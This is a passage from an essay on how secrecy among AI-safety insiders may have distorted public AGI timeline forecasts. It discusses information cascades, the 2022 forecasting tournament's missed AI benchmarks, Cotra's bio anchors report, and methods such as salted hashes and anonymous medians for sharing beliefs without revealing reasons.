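In the example of the ten insiders, the result depends on the difference between how often people publish "soon" and "late" signals. Similarly, evidence that some people gain by predicting AGI soon doesn't show which way public opinion is skewed unless someone also examines those who gain by predicting it late. In her post, Taylor showed that listeners had reason to be suspicious, but she did not measure the opposing pressures.

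Vaniver noticed something else. Taylor had written that if she had thought the technical arguments for AGI soon had merit, she would have written a substantially different post, or none at all. That might only mean that people write when they disagree and don't bother when they agree. But Vaniver suspected that **people who doubted short timelines felt encouraged to say so, while people who believed in them felt encouraged to stay silent.**

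Vaniver used the example of biological weapons. Suppose Alice avoids discussing them in public because terrorists might take an interest. Someone who thinks her fears are overblown writes a post arguing that such weapons are very hard to use, so countermeasures are a waste of money. Alice could refute the post by explaining how to kill thousands of people, but she would rather let the public be wrong. Readers then see a confident argument that nobody has answered, and may take the silence as a sign that no answer exists.

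So a sceptic who asks for public evidence of short timelines and gets no answer has learned less than it seems. But Vaniver also thought the community couldn't let anyone take over its reasoning just by being concerned about what was safe to say, and saw no obvious alternative.

Someone who presents only the evidence for one side can still be right. One participant in the discussion returned about six years later and admitted to having been far too pessimistic about AI's practical and economic impact. This person now thought that AI's promoters, whatever their motives, had been right in 2019 that people underrated it.

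### A herd that few members can see past

People inside the community could see that their friends were frightened but often couldn't find out why. In the 2019 thread that Riceissa started, they were compared to a running herd, where most of the animals never see the jaguar but trust that the others have a good reason to run.

The commenter who made the comparison had seen the same thing at British railway stations. When a train is cancelled, only a few of the fifty passengers can see the board that shows the replacement platform, but soon all of them are walking to that platform. The commenter had also sometimes been first off a train at an unfamiliar station, guessed which way the exit was, set off confidently and found everyone following.

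This is an information cascade, in which people adopt a belief because others hold it, without seeing the evidence themselves. LessWrong's *Information Cascades* points out that each person may be acting rationally while the community's opinion drifts away from reality.

*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) explains how a cascade starts. In its simplest model, people take turns choosing between two actions, and everyone can see what earlier people did but not their evidence. Suppose the choice is whether to prepare for AGI soon, and each person has a private signal that is right 70% of the time.

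1. Ann goes first and follows her own signal. It says "soon", so she prepares.
2. Bob can tell what Ann's signal was. His own also says "soon", so he prepares too. If it had said "late", the two signals would have cancelled out and, in this model, he would have followed his own.
3. Carol can infer two "soon" signals. Even if hers says "late", the balance still favours "soon", so she prepares whatever her signal says.
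4. Dan learns nothing from Carol's choice, because she would have made it with either signal. He is in the same position as she was, and so is everyone after him.

However many people join, the cascade still rests on Ann's and Bob's signals. If each signal is right with probability *p*, the chance that a cascade in this model is right is:

P = p² / (p² + (1 − p)²)

With *p* = 0.7 this is about 84%. If 25 people pooled their signals and went with the majority, they would be right about 98% of the time. Even when signals are barely better than guesses, fewer than four people on average act on their own evidence before a cascade begins. The order of the signals also matters. If the first two are "soon" and the next two are "late", everyone prepares, but if the same four arrive in the reverse order, nobody does.

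Bikhchandani and colleagues contrast a group whose members see only one another's actions with one whose members can also see one another's signals. In the second group, evidence keeps building up, and later members become almost certain to choose correctly. People who show that they are frightened but won't say why make their community more like the first group. Someone who hides dangerous evidence from AI developers may therefore also stop friends from finding out how little evidence the group has.

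The model leaves out things that could protect a real community. It gives people only two choices. If their actions could vary smoothly with their beliefs, as when people state exact probabilities, those actions would reveal their evidence and the cascade need not form. Rationalists had a habit of stating exact probabilities, but this commenter heard worry in "hushed tones", which reveals much less. Cascades in the model are also fragile, because modest public news can outweigh the two signals they rest on.

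The commenter gave Arnold and Qiaochu as examples of people whose short timelines seemed to depend heavily on trust. Qiaochu took short timelines very seriously but had never worked out a date with an explicit model. Another commenter also thought cascades had probably occurred. The first commenter considered such trust perfectly reasonable for any one person, but worried when a community was both running from a danger and advising its members not to share the information they needed to judge it. The first commenter also doubted that the people keeping secrets had thought enough about the downsides, though the secrecy made that impossible to tell.

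Two examples can't show how much of the community's belief was second-hand, and neither can Ord's eight forecasts from FHI. Their medians were too far apart for a strict cascade, but five fell within three years of one another. Colleagues could have produced that cluster by influencing one another for months or by separately weighing the same public evidence.

### Too late outside, too sure inside

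Secrecy can make outsiders expect AGI too late while making insiders too sure that it will come soon. Suppose that exactly five of the same ten insiders have evidence of their own. Three have "late" signals, which they publish. Two have "soon" signals, but only one of these is public. The other five have no evidence of their own but became alarmed because those two did, and they say nothing in public.

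Anyone who knew all this would count three "late" signals and two "soon" ones, and put the chance that AGI is near at 30%. An outsider who reads the four published reports and ignores the silences gets 16%. An insider who counts seven frightened colleagues as seven "soon" signals gets 97%, even after allowing for the three "late" reports.

The insider's error grows as fear spreads. If another five people become afraid because the first seven are, and the insider counts them as well, the insider becomes more than 99.9% certain, though nobody has learned anything new about AI. The outsider still sees the same four reports. When they meet, the outsider may think the insider has joined a panic, while the insider thinks the outsider hasn't heard the news. They would both arrive at 30% if they knew which five people had evidence of their own, even if nobody revealed the hidden evidence.

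## Whether people were miscalibrated, and whether silence was the cause

The outsider in that example put the chance that AGI was near at 16% when the evidence supported 30%. Real outsiders may have made the same kind of mistake, but it is too early to check most predictions of AGI itself. Someone who gave it an even chance of arriving by 2050 has decades left to be right. The researchers who alarmed people in 2017 by talking of five years were too early, and so was the FHI staff member whose median was 2024, but these misses are weak evidence of miscalibration because even a well-calibrated forecaster is often wrong about a single date.

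Forecasts of nearer events are easier to score. Several predictions from the early 2020s about the cost of training AI and its results on tests can now be checked, and most forecasters expected AI to improve more slowly than it did.

### Forecasts that have come due

The largest set of such predictions comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Roughly half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, and the rest were experts on threats to humanity such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. They exchanged written arguments in teams, and the institute rewarded them for accuracy and for arguments that made other people more accurate. They stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, more than two years after OpenAI published GPT-3 and a month before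 it released ChatGPT.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) gives the probability that each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

| Achievement | Superforecasters | Experts on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
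| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

One unlikely event does not show that a forecaster was miscalibrated, since events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten. Four unlikely events are stronger evidence, but how strong depends on how closely they are linked. If the four results were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening. But a burst of AI progress would raise every score at once. If the results were as closely linked as possible, the chance of all four would equal that of the least likely one, which is 1 in 43. The corresponding figures for the experts are 1 in 500 and 1 in 12. So the superforecasters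 were almost certainly too pessimistic about AI progress, while the experts may have been partly unlucky.

Forecasters in the tournament also predicted how much a developer would spend on computing for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* gives the superforecasters' median as $35 million. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the largest training run of 2023 cost about $60 million, which already exceeded that forecast. The superforecasters also expected spending on the largest run to double only every 8.4 years until 2050. Their $35 million forecast was more than seven times what GPT-3 cost, so they did expect some growth, but they thought the rapid growth was nearly over.

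These errors did not come from a general belief that nothing changes, because the same people were too optimistic about green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 and 0.60 million. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend.

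Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher and adviser to Open Philanthropy, had a similar experience when he commissioned forecasts of AI benchmark scores from the company Hypermind. In the discussion that Yudkowsky started in December 2025, Steinhardt said that the forecasters had not seemed very good at questions about AI, or had not tried hard enough. He said that progress also surprised some very good forecasters he had consulted who specialised in AI, and that nearly everyone underestimated how fast models would improve on the MATH benchmark. According to Steinhardt, the better forecasters then adjusted quickly, and their later predictions were mostly well calibrated.

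The tournament's forecasts of AGI cannot be scored yet, and they were inconsistent. In a survey at the end, the median superforecaster gave AGI a 13% chance of arriving by 2070. About 26% of superforecasters put that chance at 50% or more, yet about 38% agreed that AGI would arrive by the end of 2072. Two extra years can hardly explain the difference. The timeline people state can evidently depend a good deal on how they are asked, so a small gap between what a person said in public and in private may not mean they were hiding anything.

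### Cotra's 2020 report

People who worked on AI safety made mistakes of their own. The best-known forecast from inside the field is the one that Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy posted on LessWrong in September 2020. It concerned **transformative AI**, which she defined as software with at least as profound an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. She worked in three steps:

1. Estimate how many arithmetic operations it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020. GPT-3 had taken about 10²³. Cotra averaged six guesses, several of them drawn from biology. The lowest, based on the computation a human brain performs while growing up, came to about 10²⁸. The highest, based on all the animal brains in evolutionary history, came to about 10⁴¹.
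2. Estimate how quickly developers' effective computing power would grow as they spent more, chips became cheaper and better algorithms got more out of each operation.
3. Find the year in which the computing power available would reach the amount needed.

Cotra's median was 2050. In *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she shared the full report through an online folder and invited comments, but asked people not to spread it widely in forms such as graphs on Twitter. She explained that the conclusions were not yet Open Philanthropy's institutional view and that the report might contain errors. She did not mention a fear of speeding up AI. For most outsiders, the main barrier was probably the report's length of more than 200 pages.

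Scott Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, finds that Cotra was roughly right about how much companies would spend and how fast chips would get cheaper. Her large error was expecting better algorithms to make training about 30% more efficient each year, when the actual gain was about 200%. Together with some smaller errors, this led her to expect effective computing power to grow about 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold. A ten-billion-fold increase takes 18 years at the rate she expected but less than ten at the actual rate. When the analyst John Crox put measured growth rates into a later version of the model, it predicted AGI in 2030.

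Cotra had based her estimate mainly on one study of image recognition, which found that the computing power needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 network, had halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower pace, a halving every two to three and a half years, because a transformative system might require progress on several problems at once. The real pace for leading models was a halving about every seven and a half months. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become an easy task.

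Cotra could have underestimated how fast algorithms would improve without anyone keeping a secret from her. Hardly anyone had studied the question, and she wrote that she had spent less time on it than on any other part of her model. Engineers at the leading laboratories may have had a better idea of how fast their algorithms were improving, but nobody has shown that they did or that they kept it from her. By 2022 Marius Hobbhahn, another AI researcher, had correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed. Cotra moved her median forecast to 2040 that August, before ChatGPT was released.

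Her method could also produce an earlier date. Kokotajlo recalled changing each number in her spreadsheet to the value he thought right and getting a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that people choose a date first and then look for numbers to support it. Kokotajlo agreed that people often do this but said playing with the model had changed his own intuitions. Either way, a reader of the public report could have reached a short timeline without hearing anything in confidence.

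### Yudkowsky's charge against Open Philanthropy

In December 2025 Yudkowsky asked readers to refute a view he had been sharing in private, that Open Philanthropy and effective altruists at Oxford had held bad beliefs about AI, that those beliefs had controlled funding, and that the organisations had promoted them "at the expense of saner beliefs". The beliefs were that AGI was probably at least 30 years away and that the chance of it ruining the world was at most about 10%. He said staff had told him in person that MIRI should expect to encounter roughly these views if it applied for a grant.

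His test was whether anyone with shorter timelines or greater fears had been able to direct a substantial amount of Open Philanthropy's money, or its publicity, before ChatGPT. Evidence that the organisation tolerated dissent would not change his mind.

One detailed reply came from a commenter, apparently Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who had previously worked at a Berkeley research centre funded by Open Philanthropy. The commenter agreed that a median of about 30 years and a 10% risk fairly summarised what Open Philanthropy believed in 2020, but thought these beliefs had made little difference to its grants for technical research. People who want to reduce the risk from AI usually focus on the possibility that advanced AI comes soon, even if they think it will probably come later, because they have more influence over that case.

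The same commenter remembered asking an Open Philanthropy staff member for their opinion and getting no answer, because the staff member did not want researchers who depended on the organisation's money to adopt its opinions. The commenter found this frustrating and argued that the researchers were opinionated enough to cope. The staff member was withholding an opinion for the sake of accuracy. When a funder does this, an information cascade is less likely because people have less to copy, but they are also left guessing what the funder thinks.

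Another commenter pointed to Open Philanthropy's 2016 statement that advanced AI had more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036. Karnofsky wrote in it that he would not have given AI such a high priority without this belief. The commenter thought most of the organisation's AI safety money had gone to work aimed at shorter timelines and higher risks than those Yudkowsky described.

The person who had overseen that work from 2016 to 2022, evidently Karnofsky, estimated in November 2021 that transformative AI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2060 and at least a 10% chance by 2036. By December 2025 he put the chance above 50% by about 2031. He accepted that his earlier timelines might count as bad, but he distinguished good predictions from good decisions. He had spent considerable time asking what Open Philanthropy should do if it had ten, five or three years left. He said very few people had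 offered comparably specific dates that contradicted his and now look better. He thought Yudkowsky's statements had implied short timelines but were hard to interpret, and he credited Kokotajlo with having been more correct.

Yudkowsky was not persuaded. He thought researchers would write papers that do more harm than good if a funder told them that AI was probably far off and probably safe, but offered to pay for some papers just in case. The replies show that the possibility of short timelines influenced grants, but not that Open Philanthropy publicly promoted a median of less than 30 years. The commenter who was apparently Shah conceded that the timelines in Cotra's report were too long.

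On the Effective Altruism Forum, where Yudkowsky posted the same charge, Owen Cotton-Barratt disputed that Open Philanthropy had been using its influence to support Cotra's conclusions. He saw the report as an earnest attempt to work out the truth and to publish the reasoning so that others could criticise it. He had disagreed with parts of it at the time but thought it improved the discussion. Yudkowsky agreed that the people involved were earnest, but thought they had failed to see how hard it is to keep one's beliefs about AI from shifting towards what pleases funders and friends.

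Others doubted that anyone had yet proved the forecasts wrong. Matthew Barnett objected that Cotra's definition of transformative AI was far more demanding than what most people mean by AGI. It required AI to make the world economy grow about ten times faster, or by 20% to 30% a year. Barnett's own median for such growth was around 2045, so he thought 2050 was still a reasonable forecast.

The definition matters a great deal. The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070, but gave economic growth above 15% a year only a 3.75% chance. AI could outperform people at most intellectual work for years before factories, laws and power supplies allowed such growth. Barnett was therefore right that Cotra's date has not been proved wrong, but her estimate of algorithmic progress has. Anyone who predicted 2050 because of that estimate should have moved to an earlier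 date.

Yudkowsky's own record is harder to score because he avoided giving dates. One commenter estimated his median date for AI killing everyone at 2028 to 2030, based on his bet with Caplan about 2030 and a December 2022 tweet saying that parents conceiving then "may have a fair chance" of seeing their child reach kindergarten. The commenter calculated that this estimate would be closer than Cotra's if AI capable of killing everyone arrived before 2037. Yudkowsky answered that saying "I don't know" is better than saying a lot of wrong things, and that he had told Cotra only that her timelines were too long. He was right about the direction of her error, but he gave readers no alternative date to score or plan around.

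### Four explanations for the same mistake

Suppose, then, that in the early 2020s most people expected AI to improve too slowly. Silence is one possible cause, and each of the alternatives would have left different traces:

- **Withheld evidence.** People who knew why AI would improve quickly kept the reasons to themselves. Outsiders' forecasts should then have become accurate soon after OpenAI published its results in 2019 and 2020, and people with access to insiders should have done far better than everyone else.
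- **Disbelief.** Outsiders saw the evidence and judged it weak. Their errors should have persisted after publication, their written reasons should mention the evidence, and they should have changed their minds when AI itself surprised them.
- **Fear of looking alarmist.** People expected AI sooner than they were willing to say. They should have done better when someone rewarded them for accuracy, and public estimates should have moved suddenly once short timelines became respectable.
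- **Incentives.** People leaned towards whatever their employers, funders or readers wanted to hear. The errors should have followed the money, and a reward for accuracy should have reduced them.

Each team in the tournament had to write down its reasoning, which gives us good evidence of how the forecasters thought. In *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, Hadshar quotes many of their explanations for the low forecasts of training costs. The forecasters knew about GPT-3, and one team used the model's cost to argue that spending had fallen behind an earlier trend, which would have required an experiment costing between $200 million and $1.5 billion by 2021. Others cited DeepMind's 2022 model Chinchilla, whose results suggested that developers had been making networks too large for the amount of text they had. These forecasters inferred that a shortage of text would hold back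 further growth. Some wondered whether the recent spending had been "just researchers showing off".

Several teams had also read Cotra. The main disagreement over spending was between people who multiplied current costs by a modest amount and people who followed her in expecting rapid growth. Her forecast of a $1 billion training run by 2025 was available to all of them, but the median superforecaster expected $35 million for 2024. They had reasons for doubting the case for scaling, some of them sensible, which turned out to be wrong. Their mistake cannot have come from somebody hiding that case from them.

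The participant in Taylor's 2019 discussion who later admitted being much too pessimistic about AI's usefulness fits the same pattern. OpenAI had announced GPT-2 five months before that discussion. Looking back, this person did not complain that anyone had hidden evidence, and still thought some of AI's promoters had argued badly for a roughly correct conclusion. People often reject a true claim because the arguments they hear for it are poor, and better arguments might have helped. But Steinhardt's forecasters changed their minds when they saw a surprising score.

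People underestimated AI progress even when they were rewarded for accuracy. The tournament's participants had a reason to state their real beliefs, and superforecasters had reputations to protect, yet on average they assigned a probability of less than 10% to the results that AI went on to achieve. Investors have an even stronger reason to be right, and one commenter noted that Open Philanthropy's advisers had made unusually large profits by betting that AI would progress faster than markets expected. Fear of looking alarmist can't easily explain why people who stood to gain by predicting fast progress failed to do so.

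Yudkowsky suspected that money had distorted the forecasts. He pointed out that when Open Philanthropy held a contest for essays that challenged its views on AI, it gave all the prizes to people who argued for longer timelines and lower risk, and he thought forecasters might have sensed which kind of disagreement it wanted. A commenter replied that forecasters who wanted to please Open Philanthropy should have predicted much faster progress, because its own staff predicted that. The commenter knew of only this contest, and believed that Open Philanthropy had taken it on only because the original sponsor, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, collapsed. One contest is too little evidence for Yudkowsky's theory, especially since the theory could explain forecasters disagreeing with a funder as easily as agreeing with it.

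Social pressure may have influenced Cotra's report more than it influenced the tournament. One reader of Alexander's essay suggested that if she had estimated algorithmic progress correctly, she might have adjusted some other number until the result sounded reasonable. Alexander had considered this but found it less likely the more he looked, because she had used almost the only study available. The reader answered that her 2022 update contained about five changes that shortened her timeline, and that none of them was simply a faster rate of algorithmic progress. So she could have reached an earlier date in 2020 in several ways. This makes unconscious bias possible but doesn't show that it occurred. Friends can also change their minds in the same direction because they have all learned something.

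### What insiders could have added

If withheld evidence was the main cause of the miscalibration, insiders should have expected the results. Forecasts about the Olympiad allow a rough check. According to a commenter in Yudkowsky's thread, Christiano had given AI about an 8% chance of reaching gold by 2025, and Yudkowsky had given it 16%. Both forecasts were low even though the two men knew many of the people who worked on AI and AI safety.

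A forecaster's surprise at an event can be measured as −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability they gave it. A forecaster who was certain of the event scores zero, and each halving of *p* adds one bit. The superforecasters' 2.3% gives 5.4 bits, Christiano's 8% gives 3.6 and Yudkowsky's 16% gives 2.6. **Copying either insider's forecast would have reduced the superforecasters' surprise by between a third and a half.** This is only one question, and neither man worked at a leading laboratory when the medal was won. Employees who did may have known more. But the comparison suggests that the people who were cautious about discussing timelines had a modest advantage over outsiders and no decisive secret.

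The insiders of 2017 had a better argument than most people, the case for scaling, but their predicted date was less accurate. An outsider who had learned only the date would have expected too much too early, and might have dismissed the argument along with the date in 2022. Learning the argument could have led outsiders to start tracking how performance rose with computing power two years before OpenAI announced GPT-2. If silence made outsiders less accurate, it probably did so mostly in those two years. The tournament took place afterwards, so it can't measure the size of that effect.

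Silence also hides who endorses a view, which outsiders cannot learn from the published evidence alone. By 2020 anyone could read the scaling laws, but few people could judge whether they would lead to AGI. Most people decide such questions partly based on who believes what. The hosts of the confidential 2018 talk took short timelines seriously but hid this from outsiders, even though the main evidence later became public. The commenter, apparently Shah, thought that some communities deferred heavily to Open Philanthropy, mostly because its staff had a reputation for thinking well, and that others deferred to Yudkowsky for the same reason.

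A trusted person's silence can matter, as it may have with the title of *AI 2027*. Yudkowsky wrote in the December 2025 thread that he had thought the title would hurt the authors' credibility once 2027 came, but had not objected because he expected an objection to have no effect. Kokotajlo replied that he was fairly confident they would have chosen another title if Yudkowsky had complained. The team had interviewed Yudkowsky for advice early in the project, and Kokotajlo had for a time favoured "What Superintelligence Looks Like". Yudkowsky called his silence a possible error. He had underestimated his influence, and people who kept quiet about their timelines may have done the same.

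Endorsements also have limited influence. Cotra put her name and her employer's reputation behind a forecast of rapidly growing investment, and some of the tournament's teams followed her, but the typical superforecaster did not. The experts had months to persuade the superforecasters and a reward for doing so, but at the end they still gave AI's achievements two and a half times the probability that the superforecasters did. If a few more respected people had spoken openly, they might have persuaded some outsiders without changing the median forecast much.

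The forecasts for green technology, however, are weak evidence that silence mattered. Many governments and companies had publicly promised cheap hydrogen and large carbon-capture plants, and forecasters were too optimistic about both. Few institutions of similar standing had said in 2022 that AI would soon win mathematics medals. Perhaps forecasters trust trends that respectable bodies endorse, in which case silence by trusted people did more damage than one would infer from the tournament's written arguments. Nobody has tested this explanation, and engineering obstacles could explain the missed climate forecasts just as well.

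Disbelief therefore best explains the errors of 2022, because the forecasters discussed the public evidence and rejected it. Silence may have made that disbelief easier, and it may have mattered more in 2017 and 2018, when outsiders had little evidence about scaling to reject. The available forecasts aren't enough to separate these effects further, because nobody ran a comparable tournament in 2017 or 2018, or asked the 2022 participants whose opinions would have changed their own.

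### Timelines at the end of 2026

Most people in the debate now expect AGI much sooner than Cotra did in 2020. In February 2026 Alexander described views ranging from the late 2020s to the 2040s, with later dates held mainly by those who think current methods will fail. The debate is now partly about what happens after AGI. In *My AI Opinions* (2026), Alexander considers the step from AI that could fill nine in ten knowledge-work jobs to AI that clearly outthinks the most brilliant people in nine out of ten fields. He gives a 50% chance that this step takes less than four years and a 25% chance that it takes less than one.

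Forecasters also have better measurements than they did in 2020. METR estimates the length of task that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time the task takes a skilled human. Most of the tasks involve software. That length was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, which METR published on 20 November 2026, reports that it has reached 27 hours for the best public models on a new set of harder tasks and is doubling about every 3.6 months.

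The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, has used this kind of measurement in its updates. Its researchers guessed that AI would start to seriously speed up its own development once it could handle tasks of a few weeks to a few months. If a few weeks means 120 working hours and a few months means 500, models starting from 27 hours would need about two to four more doublings, which would take roughly 8 to 15 months at METR's current rate. But Alexander warned that the group's threshold might correspond to a very different number on METR's scale, and the rate could change.

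In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. He gave AI's rapid advance in mathematics as a major reason, so he was responding to public results, as Steinhardt's better forecasters had.

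Two weeks later, in a debate that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI would improve itself so quickly that it surpassed every human expert before 2029. His median for the full automation of work was 2040. Patel and Erdil are predicting slightly different things, but their forecasts remain about a decade apart even though both have published their reasons and each has heard the other's.

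The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. In 2022, the superforecasters put the chance at 1% and the experts put it at 9%.

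## Ways to share a belief without sharing the reasons

Someone who fears that sharing their reasons could help an AI developer can still tell people part of what they believe. Rationalists and AI companies have suggested or tried several ways to do this. A good method lets listeners adjust their beliefs roughly as much as the hidden evidence warrants, while giving a developer little it could use.

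### Publishing two forecasts

In the 2019 discussion of Taylor's post, the commenter who listed the harms of poor public discussion also proposed a compromise in which forecasters could publish their full probability distribution, say what percentage of their reasons they were withholding, and share the rest, such as arguments based on how long other technologies took to arrive. The commenter saw very little harm in telling people which kinds of reasoning one found most persuasive, and slightly more in publishing the shareable arguments, because some readers might use them to understand the field better and make AI more capable.

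If a forecaster says only that 60% of their reasons are private, the percentage is hard to use because readers can't tell whether those reasons made the date in their forecast earlier or later. Two forecasts would be more useful, one based on everything the forecaster knows and one based only on public evidence.

Suppose a researcher gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2030, but would give it 20% on public evidence alone. These probabilities correspond to odds of 1 and 1/4, so the private evidence multiplies the odds by four. A listener who starts at 10% and trusts the researcher completely should move to about 31%. A listener who suspects the researcher overrates the evidence, and so only doubles the odds, should move to about 18%.

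If a colleague then publishes the same pair of forecasts, the trusting listener might multiply the odds by four again and reach 64%. That would be right if the colleague had separate evidence, but it would count the same evidence twice if both researchers had seen the same experiment. Forecasters should also say whether they know of anyone else relying on the same private evidence.

A developer who reads both forecasts learns that something unpublished points to an earlier date, and roughly how strongly. If the researcher is known for one line of work, the developer may guess where to look.

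### Anonymous medians

Researchers whose speciality would hint at their reasons can pool their forecasts with other people's. If FHI had published its staff's eight median forecasts from 2017 without names, outsiders would have learned roughly when the staff expected AGI and how widely they disagreed, but a developer would have learned nothing about how to build AGI or which of them to ask.

Anonymity is hard to keep in a small group. Suppose five researchers publish a median of 2036, and it falls to 2034 after one colleague joins them. Anyone who knows who joined can infer that the newcomer's date is earlier than 2036. The group can make such inferences harder by combining its answers with those of other organisations.

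The people with the most worrying reasons may also decline to take part, so the group should report how many people it asked as well as how many answered. It should collect the answers before members see each other's, as Ord did, or eight forecasts may amount to one person's opinion. Even a well-run survey can't show outsiders that a particular person they trust takes short timelines seriously, or let them check any one member's calibration.

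### Posting a hash

After the story of the confidential 2018 talk came up in the discussion that Yudkowsky started in December 2025, a commenter wished that people would more often publish hashes of beliefs they could not make public. A cryptographic hash function turns any text into a string of fixed length, which is 64 characters for the common function SHA-256. The same text always gives the same string, but changing a single letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from its string, or to find two texts that share a string.

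A forecaster can use a hash like a sealed envelope:

1. Write out the prediction exactly, for example "I give AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2030."
2. Add a **salt**, which is a long string of random characters.
3. Hash the prediction and the salt together, and post the result somewhere that shows the date and doesn't allow later changes.
4. Keep the prediction and the salt private.
5. Publish both when it is safe. Anyone can then hash them and check that the result matches the original post.

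The salt is necessary because predictions are easy to guess. With 100 possible years and 99 whole percentages, there are only 9,900 versions of the sentence in the example. A reader could hash them all in less than a second and see which matched. Adding twenty random letters and digits multiplies the number of possibilities by about 7 × 10³⁵, which is far too many to search.

A dishonest forecaster could post 30 hashes, one for each year from 2027 to 2056. If AGI arrived in 2033, the forecaster would reveal the prediction for that year and never mention the other 29, as in Davis's coin-flip trick. One defence is for forecasters to number their hashes, post them all in one place under their own names, and promise to open every one by a stated date. Readers can then count any unopened hash as a failed prediction. A forecaster could still post the other 29 under false names, so a single hash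 from a person with no history of opening them deserves little credit.

Listeners and developers learn equally little from a hash until the forecaster opens it, so it can't serve as a warning, but it can later be used to check who was right. If the researchers who alarmed people in 2017 had posted hashes of their case for scaling and opened them when GPT-3 came out, outsiders would have known whose judgement about the next few years to take seriously. They would also have seen that the same researchers' five-year date was looking too early. A forecaster can hash the date and the reasons separately to reveal the date first.

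### Waiting, and releasing in stages

Developers can also delay what they publish or release it in stages. The best-known case is GPT-2. In 2019, OpenAI released versions with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November.

The delay gave researchers time to study the smaller models. OpenAI's six-month follow-up described a study by its partners at Cornell University in which 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. OpenAI also found that software could not easily detect the model's writing. When it released the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. That could mean the caution had worked, or that the model had never been very dangerous.

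The delay did not stop others from building the same model. In August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had recently finished master's degrees at Brown University, released their own 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2, three months before OpenAI released the original. They could do this because OpenAI had described its method in February. The delay therefore withheld little from a developer deciding whether to scale up.

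Someone worried about acceleration would have to delay the explanation instead, for example by publishing a predicted date now and the reasons in two years. But reasons usually become safe to publish because other people have discovered them, and by then they tell readers little that is new. A late explanation still lets readers judge how well the forecaster reasoned, but it can't help safety researchers choose what to work on in the meantime.

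### Small circles with written rules

People can share the reasons for a belief privately with safety researchers who need them early. In one LessWrong discussion about publishing safety research, a participant argued that researchers who never publish partial solutions are betting that they can find a complete one without outside help or criticism. Another agreed, but suggested sharing some results with perhaps five or twenty people at first.

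Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) sets out detailed rules for such a circle. The company published it a little over a year before Leahy and Alfour accused the AI safety community of lying by hiding its beliefs. The policy covers only information that could directly make AI more capable, such as code or theories for training networks faster. It also forbids staff to let outsiders know that Conjecture is using or interested in a published technique for faster training, because that would draw attention to the technique, a risk Bostrom calls an attention hazard. Nothing on its list of examples resembles a forecast of when AGI will arrive.

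Every project has one of three levels:

| Level | Who may know | How a project moves to the next level down |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | People named on a written list | Every member of the project and a coordinator must agree to make it private |
| Private | Named groups, such as the staff of two organisations | Every member must agree to make it public, along with a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
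| Public | Anyone | Nobody can take it back |

The coordinator, Leahy, had access to every secret. Any new project that might conceivably make AI more capable was to start out secret. Staff could tell colleagues only that they were working on something secret. As Taylor remembered it, MIRI's researchers were not even supposed to ask.

Conjecture justified the short lists with some arithmetic. If each person has a 95% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that 30 people all do so is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. At 99% each it is 74%, and at 90% it is 4%. For five people at 95% each, it is 77%. The calculation treats leaks as independent, but it shows why the lists have to stay short.

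A commenter worried that requiring everyone to agree would paralyse an organisation that has to move fast. If a project has five members and each has a 20% chance of wrongly objecting to a harmless release, all five will approve it only about a third of the time. This is the reverse of the unilateralist's curse, and Conjecture accepted this risk because it thought a leak could be catastrophic.

People inside the circle can examine the evidence and change their minds as far as it warrants, but outsiders learn nothing unless they ask. Under Conjecture's policy, staff should aim for Yudkowsky's meta-honesty, so if asked directly, they should say they are following a policy that hides things and explain why. Another LessWrong post, *Private alignment research sharing and coordination*, points out that rules like these are mainly designed to contain information and do little to help researchers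 in different circles find out that they are working on the same problem. Conjecture did provide for joint projects, in which the two organisations were to choose someone they both trusted to settle disagreements about disclosure.

### A judge whom both sides trust

Taylor had suggested a similar arrangement in 2019. Alice tells a dangerous secret to Carol, whom both Alice and Bob trust. Carol then tells Bob how dangerous the secret is without revealing it. The same method could work for timelines if Carol reported how strongly Alice's reasons support an early date.

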